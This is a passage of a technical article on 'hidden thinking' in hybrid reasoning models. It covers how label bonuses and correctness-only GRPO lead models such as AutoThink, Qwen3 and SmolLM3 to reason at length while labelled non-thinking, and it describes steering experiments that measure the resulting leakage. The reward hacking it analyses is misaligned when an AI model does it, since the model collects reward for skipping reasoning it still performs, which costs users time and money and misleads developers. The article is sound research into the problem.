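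AutoThink's non-thinking responses shrank by more than half from stage 2 to stage 3, where Tu and colleagues add a reward for shorter correct responses. Token counts can't show whether the model stopped reasoning after the closing tag or does the same reasoning in fewer words.

Marker words help a little in detecting hidden thinking. In Gan and colleagues' chart of marker words in non-thinking responses, AutoThink ranks highest, followed by AdaptThink, TNT and Thinkless. By length, however, AutoThink's last stage looks better than two of the three AdaptThink models. That would fit a model that learned to shorten its reasoning rather than stop.

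The length of AdaptThink's non-thinking responses doesn't follow the size of the bonus, δ, in any simple way. The responses are longest at δ = 0.02 and shortest at δ = 0.05, and they average 3,246 tokens even at δ = 0, when there is no bonus for the non-thinking label.

Thinkless has the lowest rate of hidden thinking in non-thinking mode, but it rarely uses that mode. Its responses averaged 8,373 tokens overall, more than those of any other trained model in the table except AutoThink's second stage. A low rate of hidden thinking therefore doesn't show that a model uses few tokens. A model that rarely picks non-thinking mode may also be picking it only for its easiest questions, where it has little need for hidden reasoning. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) observes that reasoning models can recover their reasoning steps even when a prompt suppresses explicit thinking, and its training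 method relies on them doing so mainly on harder questions.

Small differences in this table may not be meaningful, because the published figures are not fully consistent. An average of the two modes, weighted by how often each model used them, should equal the model's overall average on each benchmark. Most of the figures match to within about 5%, but a few are off by 8% to 18%, and AutoThink stage 1's overall figures for Minerva and AMC23 appear to be swapped. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between 837 tokens and 5,876.

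The AIME figures for TNT are also weak because they probably come from very few responses. If TNT attempted each of AIME24's 30 problems 16 times, a common number in this literature, the 1.7% of responses in which it skipped thinking would be eight responses. Gan and colleagues put TNT's rate of reward hacking below 10% on every dataset they tested. With eight responses, the only possible rate below 10% is zero, and zero out of eight is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The claim has much better support on AMC23 and Olympiad, where TNT skipped thinking in 29% and 21% of its responses.

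### The ablation

Released models differ in many ways besides the reward, so the comparison above can't isolate the cause. An ablation, which removes one component and keeps the rest, comes closer to isolating it. Gan and colleagues trained the same starting model once with TNT's reward and once with the plain label bonus (the four values of AutoThink's basic reward). The second reward lacks only TNT's penalty for non-thinking responses that exceed the length cap.

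They then measured how often marker words appeared in non-thinking responses, averaged over Minerva, AMC23 and Olympiad:

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label bonus | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| TNT | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

This is the strongest evidence that a label bonus can produce hidden thinking on a large scale. Hidden thinking was rare at step 100 and nearly universal by step 500, as one would expect if GRPO kept reinforcing an occasional lucky response. The length data are consistent with this. Under the plain bonus, non-thinking responses on the training problems became much longer after a certain point, and the model's overall token use on AIME24 never settled at a lower level.

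A rough calculation shows that greater length alone can't explain why so many more of the plain-bonus responses contained a marker word. TNT's final model averaged about 800 tokens in non-thinking mode on these three benchmarks. If 5.1% of such responses contain a marker and markers are scattered at random, there is about one marker per 15,000 tokens. At that density, a response would need over 40,000 tokens, more than the test allowed, to have a 94.2% chance of containing one. The plain-bonus model must therefore also have used marker words far more densely.

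Gan and colleagues' ablation leaves out both AIME sets, which had too few non-thinking responses to give stable percentages, and covers only three checkpoints because of the cost of testing. They measured nothing between steps 300 and 500, so we can't tell whether the jump was sudden. They also appear to have done only one training run per reward. Another run might reach 94% earlier or later, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

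The 94.2% rate comes from one small model after 500 training steps with the plain bonus. It is not the rate for AutoThink as released, which also had label balancing and further training stages.

TNT's remaining 5.1% is harder to interpret because some of those responses may contain real hidden thinking and others only a harmless "wait". At rates this low, someone has to read the responses to tell the difference, and the published results don't include that check.

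### Larger models and other subjects

There is little evidence on larger models with a label bonus. Gan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight version of TNT, and its non-thinking responses averaged 1,202 tokens. It used non-thinking mode for 58% of Minerva problems, compared with 11% for the smaller version, so the average is based on more responses. But they didn't separate the modes for AutoThink or AdaptThink at this size, so the only available figure is for the model with the remedy.

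Other studies used larger models and no label bonus. Liu and Honavar trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it only in non-thinking mode. The training raised the model's marker density in that mode from 3.08 to 11.85 per thousand tokens and its average response length from 4,268 to 9,293 tokens. The changes were almost as large on Qwen3-4B. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found marker words in the non-thinking responses of released Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

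Those Qwen3 counts are unreliable, however. *Path-Lock Expert* reports two measurements of the released Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode on AIME24. The model averaged 12,506 tokens and 0.17 marker words per answer in one, and 4,636 tokens and 2.54 marker words in the other. Accuracy was similar, at 23% and 21%. Different generation settings may explain the gap, but because marker counts can differ fifteenfold for the same model and problems, an isolated count is weak evidence. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as Gan and colleagues' ablation, are much more reliable.

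Outside mathematics, Gan and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-weight models on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. AdaptThink's three models had used 42% to 60% fewer tokens than the original model in mathematics, but on GPQA Diamond they used 17,627 to 19,388, slightly more than the original's 17,343. They may have used thinking mode for nearly every question or reasoned at length after the closing tag, but we can't tell which because the results don't separate the modes.

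*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* provides more direct evidence from hybrid models that its researchers trained by imitation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the hybrid based on Qwen2.5-7B produced 9,073 marker words in non-thinking mode, compared with 13 for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The ones based on Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the same pattern, with 14,858 compared with 13 for Llama and 2,906 compared with 21 for Phi-4. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the Qwen hybrid produced 80 marker words and the other two produced none. Reasoning in non-thinking mode therefore occurs outside mathematics too, but its frequency varies greatly with the task.

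No published rate of hidden thinking seems to exist for any model above 7 billion weights trained with a label bonus, or for any closed model. A customer who turns off thinking in a closed model can read the whole answer, measure its length, count its marker words or give it to a judge. But the customer can't see what the developer rewarded in training, so even a high count would show only that the model reasons in its answers, not that a bonus taught it to.

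## Why does hidden thinking appear even when no bonus is paid for it?

Hidden thinking also appears in models that never received a label bonus, and it has at least two other causes. Developers may release a hybrid model with its two modes only partly separated, and further training that rewards only correct answers can then erode that separation.

### Incomplete separation in Qwen3

Alibaba fine-tuned only its largest Qwen3 models directly on the mixture of filled and empty thinking blocks. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes by imitating the large ones.

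*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares Qwen3-8B in each mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model of similar size with no thinking mode. The marker counts are the total uses of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words across all responses to a test set.

| | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24: accuracy | 63% | 24% | 7% |
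| AIME24: average tokens | 11,394 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| AIME24: marker words | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| MATH500: accuracy | 93% | 83% | 60% |
| MATH500: average tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| MATH500: marker words | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| GPQA: accuracy | 59% | 48% | 30% |
| GPQA: average tokens | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| GPQA: marker words | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

On AIME24, turning thinking off cuts tokens by almost two-thirds and correct answers by more than half. But the non-thinking responses are still over twice as long as Qwen2.5's, and they contain some marker words, while Qwen2.5's have none.

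In one AIME24 problem, a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle, and the task is to find the length of a chord as a fraction, then add the numerator and denominator. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B finds that the chord's length is 100/13 and correctly answers 113. In non-thinking mode, it leaves the thinking block empty, starts the solution with "Step 1", and then writes "Wait — this is not correct" in the solution itself. It still gives a wrong final answer, 51.

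Such moments are fairly rare. Based on the figures in the table, Qwen3-8B uses marker words about 20 to 28 times as often per token in thinking mode as in non-thinking mode. Judging by wording alone, non-thinking mode suppresses most of the model's usual self-checking.

The language-model judge's figures for Qwen3-8B are much higher, at 92% on MATH500, 98% on AIME24 and 96% on GPQA Diamond, but they may cover only responses already flagged for marker words.

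Qwen2.5 is an imperfect comparison because it is also much weaker at mathematics, and a better solution to a hard problem may be longer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* provides a closer comparison between two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. The first was trained only on non-thinking examples, and the second on about five thinking examples for every four non-thinking ones. On MATH500, the first averaged 430 tokens, used no marker words and scored 53%. The second, in its non-thinking mode, averaged 2,971 tokens, used 64,622 marker words and scored 77%.

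Learning to think in one mode therefore changed what the model did in the other, though it is hard to say how strongly. On AIME24, the mixed model averaged only 854 tokens and produced a single marker word, which is odd if it had learned to reason wherever reasoning helps. For what appears to be the same 80,000-example mixture, the paper elsewhere reports 1,086 tokens and 5,917 marker words on MATH500, less than a tenth of the first count.

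Neither model received any reward in this experiment, so reward hacking can't explain the difference. The models learned by imitation, and behavior from one mode carried over to the other.

Releasing the non-thinking model separately doesn't guarantee direct answers either. *Path-Lock Expert* describes Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a non-thinking release, but the model averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME24 and got 63% right. In one of the paper's measurements, the hybrid Qwen3-4B with thinking turned on had similar results, averaging 11,596 tokens and getting 62% right. Qwen3-4B-Instruct used only about two marker words per response, compared with the hybrid's 46, so counting marker words would have missed most of the similarity.

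### What happened to SmolLM3

The clearest account of the second cause comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Its *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how it trained a hybrid model with 3 billion weights, released in July 2025. Before teaching the model to switch modes, the developers trained it on four passes through 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, including reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then fine-tuned it on slightly more non-thinking text than thinking text, and finally trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. As in Qwen3, each non-thinking response starts with an empty thinking block. The released model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 with thinking and 9.3% without.

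The SmolLM3 team released the model without any reinforcement learning, mostly because they ran short of time. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how they tried it later. Before this training, the median response on AIME 2025 was about 2,000 tokens in non-thinking mode and about 16,000 in thinking mode, with some responses far longer. The team wanted to raise accuracy in both modes without changing these lengths too radically.

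Training began in non-thinking mode only, using plain GRPO on problems from Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with verified answers. The reward included no bonus for a label, and no prompt asked for a long chain of thought.

Reward and accuracy both rose, but so did response length, which Hugging Face says exploded. The developers read the responses and found long chains of thought with "Wait" scattered through them. They concluded that training had made the non-thinking mode very similar to the thinking mode.

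Their published sample shows that some of this was unnecessary. The model must find the length of a train that travels at 46 km/h and takes 46 seconds to pass a jogger, who is running at 10 km/h and starts 340 metres ahead of the engine. The train gains 10 metres per second on the jogger, or 460 metres in total, so its length is 460 − 340 = 120 metres. The model finds the speed difference almost at once, but then writes "Wait", converts both speeds again and gets the same result. It writes "Wait" again and starts to question who is ahead of whom.

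The experiment covers one small model, and Hugging Face reports it mainly through charts and this one sample. The developers later brought the length back under control by penalizing overlong responses. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives numbers for nearly the same set-up in three Qwen3 models, also trained with GRPO in non-thinking mode and with a reward that depends only on the answer. The tests used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

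| Model | Average tokens, before → after | Reflection words per response, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 |

In thinking mode, the original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words on the same problems. The trained models had moved towards these levels but were still far below them. Training was short, at 67 steps for the 8-billion-weight model, and the paper doesn't establish what longer training would do.

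### Why grading only the answer favours longer reasoning

A reward for correctness doesn't penalize extra tokens, so reasoning increases the reward whenever it helps the model answer correctly, with or without a label bonus. A model trained only in non-thinking mode has to do any reasoning in the solution part, because the prompt has already closed the thinking block.

Suppose a model reasons in 10% of its responses to a question in non-thinking mode, and is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.44, so a response with reasoning averages 0.36 above that and a direct answer 0.04 below. Training therefore makes reasoning more common. By the time 90% of the responses contain it, the average reward has risen to 0.76, and a direct answer, though still right 40% of the time, averages 0.36 below it.

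Because the two modes are not completely separated, a hybrid model sometimes reasons in non-thinking mode, and GRPO can reinforce those first few responses. Even a model with no thinking mode may produce a few responses with reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, produced phrases such as "wait" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning.

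*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tests the mechanism directly on the original Qwen3-8B. The researchers sampled 20 non-thinking responses to each of 256 training questions and split them into groups of five, as in training. They measured how much each response resembled thinking by comparing how probable its words were under the original model after a thinking-mode prompt and after a non-thinking one.

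Correct responses looked more like thinking than incorrect responses to the same question. The difference averaged only 3 percentile points, but it was widest on hard questions, where one response in five was correct. GRPO also gives a correct response the most credit on these questions.

The researchers then applied a single training update and measured the model's internal activations on a scale from 0 (the original non-thinking mode) to 1 (the original thinking mode). The update moved the model 0.0075 toward thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that credit no longer went to the right responses, the model moved 0.0022 in the opposite direction. Reinforcing every response equally barely moved it (+0.0006). The effect of one update is tiny, but real training uses many, and the shuffled control makes it hard to attribute the drift to training in general.

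It is less clear whether the reward for right answers or the penalty for wrong ones does more of the work. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, once using only its correct responses, once using only its wrong ones, and once with ordinary GRPO, which uses both. They then compared the results with the original model's thinking mode on the MATH test set:

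| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking mode | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Trained on wrong responses only | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 93.9% | 98.2% |

Training on correct responses alone didn't improve the model, and lowered some of its scores. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how each training signal affects the model's choice of next word. Reinforcing a correct response strengthens what the model already tends to do, which in non-thinking mode is mostly to answer directly. Penalising a wrong response shifts probability from it to alternatives that were already plausible, which in a hybrid model include its thinking-mode habits.

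In the single-update test, however, the positive advantages alone moved Qwen3-8B towards thinking by +0.0072, slightly more than the negative ones alone (+0.0057). The two experiments may differ because they weight correct answers differently. GRPO's positive advantages give more weight to correct answers to hard questions, whereas the positive-only objective in Zhu and colleagues' paper gives every correct response the same reward of +1, including the many direct answers to easy questions. This explanation is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

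A correctness reward also doesn't lengthen responses on every set of problems. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, using a method closely related to GRPO. Its responses became much shorter when they trained it on one set of science and diagram questions, but grew longer when they added harder mathematics problems. This fits the explanation, because reasoning earns no extra reward on questions the model can answer without it.

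### Does GRPO's length averaging add to the problem?

Part of the growth might come from the algorithm's arithmetic. Standard GRPO divides a response's contribution to the update by its length. Leaving aside the limit on the size of an update, each token in response i then carries this weight, where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the response:

$$\text{weight per token} = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}$$

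With advantages of +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, the weights are:

| Response | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

Dividing by response length gives a correct response ten times as much reinforcement per token as one ten times as long, which favours brevity. A longer wrong response likewise gets less penalty per token, so training favours length when the model is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias and found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't include it.

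The bias weakens both the credit for long hidden thinking that succeeds and the penalty for long hidden thinking that fails. Which effect is larger should depend on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard training sets the bias lengthens responses until the model can solve most of the questions. A hybrid model restricted to non-thinking mode gets more questions wrong than it would with thinking, so it is probably more prone to this lengthening.

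Several groups take the bias seriously. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that people have mistaken disproportionately long wrong answers for models "learning to reason". *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones in a small Qwen3 base model trained with GRPO's averaging. That pattern alone is weak evidence of the bias, because hard questions lead to both long responses and wrong ones.

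In a more useful test, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems with each version. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both versions, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only under ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets. The bias therefore seems to account for some of the excess length, but the initial growth happens without it.

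Liu, Yin and colleagues think the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance within each GRPO update, so the bias matters even less. They consider it serious mainly in GSPO, the related algorithm they were studying, where more of the wrong responses drop out of the update and the model drifts towards short answers.

Length averaging isn't necessary for hidden thinking to appear. The best evidence comes from the three Qwen3 models in the table of response lengths. Their training weighted every token equally, without dividing by the length of each response, and their responses still became about 1.9 to 2.7 times as long. Length averaging could still have enlarged the effect in SmolLM3, and a rerun with Dr. GRPO would show by how much.

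Those Qwen3 runs did keep the other division, by the group's standard deviation, which can also lengthen responses. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the division, responses grew faster and stayed longer than without it, and the reward stalled after an early rise. The growth also appeared when training used only the negative advantages, but not when it used only the positive ones. It is unknown whether this happens in a hybrid model's non-thinking mode.

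*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that length averaging encourages longer output when a model is trained only on wrong responses, and shorter output when it is trained only on correct ones. The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse averages over length, so wrong-only training may have reached thinking-mode accuracy partly because this bias pushed the model towards long responses. However, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* also reports that its own experiments showed the same pattern of performance when repeated with a corrected version of GRPO.

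### Reward hacking or unlocked ability?

Hugging Face calls SmolLM3's behavior "a form of reward hacking", but Zhu and colleagues consider a related effect in Qwen3-4B a success and describe it as activating the model's latent reasoning capabilities. They also list resistance to reward hacking among the advantages of a simple right-or-wrong reward.

They can disagree because they had different goals. Hugging Face wanted a non-thinking mode that was more accurate and still short. The reward measured only accuracy, so the model raised its score by writing longer responses, which fits the usual definition of reward hacking.

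Zhu and colleagues studied which training signals bring out ability that a model already has. They chose Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode because the model's performance in thinking mode shows that the ability is there. For that purpose, a model that reasons well after an empty thinking block has succeeded. Response length wasn't part of the goal, so longer responses didn't count against the model. Their accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from longer responses, so the resemblance to SmolLM3 is likely but not established.

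*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes a change in "mode control" instead of using either term. It means that behaviour once tied to thinking mode becomes easier to produce in the other mode. This describes the model's behaviour without assuming anyone's intent. The paper supports this account with interventions on the model's weights and activations, which are also relevant to how much of the accuracy gain is new.

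Even on Hugging Face's terms, there is a reasonable case against calling SmolLM3's hidden thinking reward hacking. The answers the checker marked correct were correct, so SmolLM3 received no reward by mistake. AutoThink's reward, by contrast, gives an extra point for skipping the thinking, and a response with hidden thinking gets that point without skipping it. SmolLM3's developers left part of what they wanted out of the reward. Some people would call that a badly specified reward and reserve "hacking" for cases where the measurement itself is wrong.

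But Hugging Face's reading seems more natural for a model that people will use. People usually turn thinking off to save time or money, and a non-thinking mode that reasons at length defeats that purpose. The "unlocking" also gives them little they didn't already have. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO-trained model scored 93.9% on MATH without a thinking block, and the original would have scored 94.5% with thinking turned on.

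## How much of the accuracy gain in non-thinking mode comes from hidden thinking?

Training a hybrid model in non-thinking mode can more than double its accuracy in that mode. The model may have become better at answering directly, or it may have started using the reasoning it already had in thinking mode after an empty thinking block. Liu and Honavar call the part of the gain that depends on this reasoning "thinking leakage". They estimate that it accounts for 42% to 79% of the gain in nine trained models, depending on the model.

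Counting marker words like "wait" can't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from hidden thinking, because a model may write them more often but get more answers right for some other reason. Liu and Honavar instead altered the models' internal state during generation and measured the change in accuracy.

### Models and training

The audit covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B. Liu and Honavar trained each of them in non-thinking mode only, using three methods:

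- GRPO, for up to 500 steps, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates reasoning traces from a public dataset.
- On-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes a response and a frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", gives its own probabilities for each next token. The teacher also sees a reference solution, and the model in training learns to match its predictions.

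Each model's checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, answered 120 competition problems 16 times each. The problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025 and two 2025 rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

### Turning "more like thinking" into a number

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer hands the next one a long list of numbers, called activations, which is 4,096 numbers long in Qwen3-8B. The audit uses the activations at layer 20, a little past the middle of the stack, and goes like this:

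1. Run the original model in both modes and average its activations over all the tokens it writes in each.
2. Subtract the non-thinking average from the thinking average. The result is a direction in activation space that leads from one mode to the other.
3. Run the trained model in non-thinking mode, average its activations, and measure how far training has moved them along that direction. A drift of 0 means no movement and 1 means the whole distance to thinking mode.
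4. Let the original model write in non-thinking mode while adding some multiple of the direction at every token. This is steering.
5. Let the trained model write in non-thinking mode while subtracting exactly its own drift. This is counter-steering.

An invented example with two activations instead of 4,096 shows what step 5 removes. Suppose the original model averages (2, 1) without thinking and (6, 4) with thinking, so the direction is (4, 3). After training, the non-thinking average is (5, 2), a shift of (3, 1). The drift is the part of the shift that lies along the direction:

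$$\text{drift} = \frac{3 \times 4 + 1 \times 3}{4^2 + 3^2} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.6$$

Counter-steering subtracts 0.6 × (4, 3) = (2.4, 1.8). The average is then (2.6, 0.2), which differs from the original (2, 1) only at right angles to the direction, because counter-steering does not remove changes that training made at right angles.

In the real models, training made the activations in the two modes more similar. The angle between Qwen3-8B's average thinking and non-thinking activations was 11.31 degrees before GRPO, 6.66 after 200 steps and 5.48 after 500. It was mostly the non-thinking average that changed, moving by 66% of the original gap between the modes, while the thinking average moved by 10%.

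A model that had learned to write better solutions might also have moved along the thinking direction, so Liu and Honavar built a second direction, from non-thinking responses towards the solution parts of thinking-mode responses. On average, the checkpoints hardly moved along it. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated strongly with how well the shift lined up with the thinking direction (0.92), but much less with how well it lined up with the solution direction (0.25).

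### The leakage ratio for one checkpoint

A trained model differs from the original in its weights and in how far its activations have moved towards thinking mode. Steering and counter-steering change the second without changing the first, which gives four combinations. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, the accuracies are:

| | Original position | Position after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 17.8% (measured) | 27.3% (by steering) |
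| **Trained weights** | 34.9% (by counter-steering) | 47.2% (measured) |

Training raised accuracy by 29.4 points. Counter-steering took away 12.3 of them. The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that disappears:

$$\lambda = \frac{47.2 - 34.9}{47.2 - 17.8} = \frac{12.3}{29.4} \approx 42\%$$

The other 17.1 points remained after counter-steering.

The top row of the table gives a second estimate. Steering the original model by the same distance raised its accuracy by 9.5 points, or 32% of the gain. The two estimates needn't agree, because the same amount of steering can affect the trained model's accuracy more than the original's. Liu and Honavar treat their similarity as a check on the method, and define the ratio by counter-steering.

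### Steering the original model

With a larger push, steering can do almost everything that training did. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where a push of 1 is the full distance between the modes:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Markers per 1,000 tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, non-thinking | 17.8% | 3.1 | 4,268 |
| Push of 0.5 | 23.1% | 5.6 | 4,940 |
| Push of 1 | 33.5% | 10.3 | 6,850 |
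| Push of 1.5 | 43.5% | 15.3 | 10,773 |
| Push of 2 | 45.1% | 17.8 | 14,587 |
| Best GRPO checkpoint | 47.2% | 11.9 | 9,293 |
| Original, thinking | 55.7% | 18.3 | 17,782 |

The best steered result recovers 93% of the best checkpoint's gain here, 92% on Qwen3-4B and 110% on MiniCPM. Steering changes no weights, so the original model must already have been able to solve many of the problems that training appeared to teach it.

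This doesn't show that leakage explains over 90% of the gain. Training moved Qwen3-8B about two-thirds of the way towards thinking mode, while the steered model needed a push of 2, roughly three times as far. The steered model also wrote 57% more tokens than the trained one and still scored slightly lower.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* makes a similar comparison between a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B and the original model steered to use about as many reflection words. The steered model scored 29% on AIME problems, and the trained model scored 43%. So training did more than make the model say "wait" more often, though it may only have also taught the model when checking is worthwhile.

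### Reversing the shift

Liu and Honavar counter-steered fifteen checkpoints. Nine had gained at least 12 points of accuracy and moved towards thinking mode. Four had no usable gain, so a ratio would mean little for them. The other two had moved away from thinking mode and become less accurate.

The next table covers the nine. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the estimate from steering the original model by the same distance.

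| Checkpoint | Before training | After training | After counter-steering | Leakage ratio | Estimate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO, step 500 | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO, step 200 | 17.8% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% | 73% |
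| Qwen3-4B, GRPO, step 450 | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO, step 200 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 28.4% | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 16.0% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 59% | 49% |
| MiniCPM, GRPO, step 500 | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% | 44% |
| MiniCPM, GRPO, step 200 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 24.3% | 49% | 67% |

Counter-steering removed an average of 54.5% of the accuracy gain and 63.8% of the increase in marker density. The steering estimates average about 45% and range from 28% to 73%. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the audit, but the percentage for a given checkpoint depends noticeably on the estimation method, especially for GRPO on the two Qwen models.

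A high ratio also doesn't mean that a method leaks more. On Qwen3-8B, counter-steering lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for the GRPO checkpoint, 15.0 for fine-tuning and 12.1 for self-distillation. Self-distillation has the highest ratio because its total gain was only 15.3 points. It kept 3.2 points of that gain after counter-steering, while GRPO kept 17.1.

### Does counter-steering just damage the model?

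Changing a model's activations could lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to hidden thinking. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering can move activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, making the output incoherent. The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that this damage grows with the strength of the steering.

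As controls, Liu and Honavar counter-steered the best checkpoint of each model along a random direction and along the solution-part direction, and accuracy barely changed. This is weaker evidence for the Qwen models than it looks. The size of each push depended on how far training had moved the model along that direction, and the Qwen models had barely moved, so the pushes were tiny. A random push as large as the one along the thinking direction would be a better test. MiniCPM had moved about half as far along the solution direction as along the thinking direction, so its solution-direction control was a substantial push. It changed accuracy from 43.6% to 45.1%, whereas removing the thinking drift reduced accuracy to 30.4%.

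The two reverse-drift checkpoints are a better control. Their drift is negative, so subtracting it pushes them *towards* thinking mode. If any interference lowered accuracy, theirs should fall, but it rose from 16.2% to 17.9% and from 6.8% to 8.5%. Subtracting twice the drift raised it to 20.1% and 9.8%. These gains are small and come from two poor checkpoints of one model, but they are in the expected direction and grow with the amount subtracted.

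Counter-steering made the models repeat themselves more. Liu and Honavar report that when they kept only responses that ended normally, 91% of the accuracy loss remained. The accuracies they give for this check match the average of the best GRPO checkpoints, where loops affected only 4.5% to 6.8% of counter-steered responses. Looping was much more common in the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, where the share of looping responses rose from 4.8% to 28.2%, compared with 7.9% for the original model. If the extra looping responses would otherwise have been right at the model's usual rate, looping alone would explain nearly 8 of the 12 points it lost. The true figure is probably lower because loops tend to occur on hard questions, but the 79% at the top of the published range is still the least reliable figure in that range.

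The ratios may also be somewhat high because counter-steering lowers the accuracy of the *original* Qwen3-8B too, from 17.8% to 11.1% for a push of 1. A push of the size used on the GRPO checkpoint would lower the original's accuracy by about 4 points, a third of what the checkpoint lost. Some of that drop may be damage from the steering, and some may be the loss of hidden thinking that the original already did in non-thinking mode, since its marker words also became rarer.

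### What one direction can miss

The ratio could equally be too low. Counter-steering returns the average activation to its old position along one direction at one layer, but it doesn't restore the model's original writing. After counter-steering, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still produced 9.7 markers per thousand tokens, compared with 3.1 for the original model, and its responses were nearly three times as long. Most of its hidden thinking seems to have remained, and any accuracy that this thinking provided counts towards the remainder.

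Liu and Honavar tested part of this problem by removing the entire average shift at layer 20, not just the part along the thinking direction. The best GRPO checkpoint's accuracy fell to 32.5%, compared with 34.9% when they removed only the thinking direction. The direction therefore captures most of what an average shift at that layer can explain. It can't capture changes that vary from token to token, such as a tendency to reconsider only after a suspicious result, or changes that other layers make.

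*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used a broader intervention on Qwen3-8B. It fed the same text to the original model under each mode's prompt and found eight directions per layer that capture the difference in activations. It then replaced the GRPO-trained model's activations along these directions with the original model's while the trained model was writing, at every token and in all but the last layer. It also did the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values.

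| Activations exchanged | Share of gain removed from trained model | Share of gain transferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| Eight thinking directions | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions in which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |
| One thinking direction | 22% | not tested |

Here a single direction did no better than the directions of greatest variation, a control not specific to thinking. This seems to count against a one-direction audit, but the interventions differ. The single direction came from identical text under two prompts, while Liu and Honavar's came from the different text the model writes in each mode, and so probably includes more of the style and content of long reasoning. The experiment is also small, with 180 responses per condition. The whole gain is 40 extra correct answers. The eight directions removed 30 of these, and the single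 direction removed 9.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, so a direction that steers well may not be the one the model uses. Liu and Honavar's direction is at least stable. When they estimated it again from 120 different problems, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the original, where 1 means the two point the same way.

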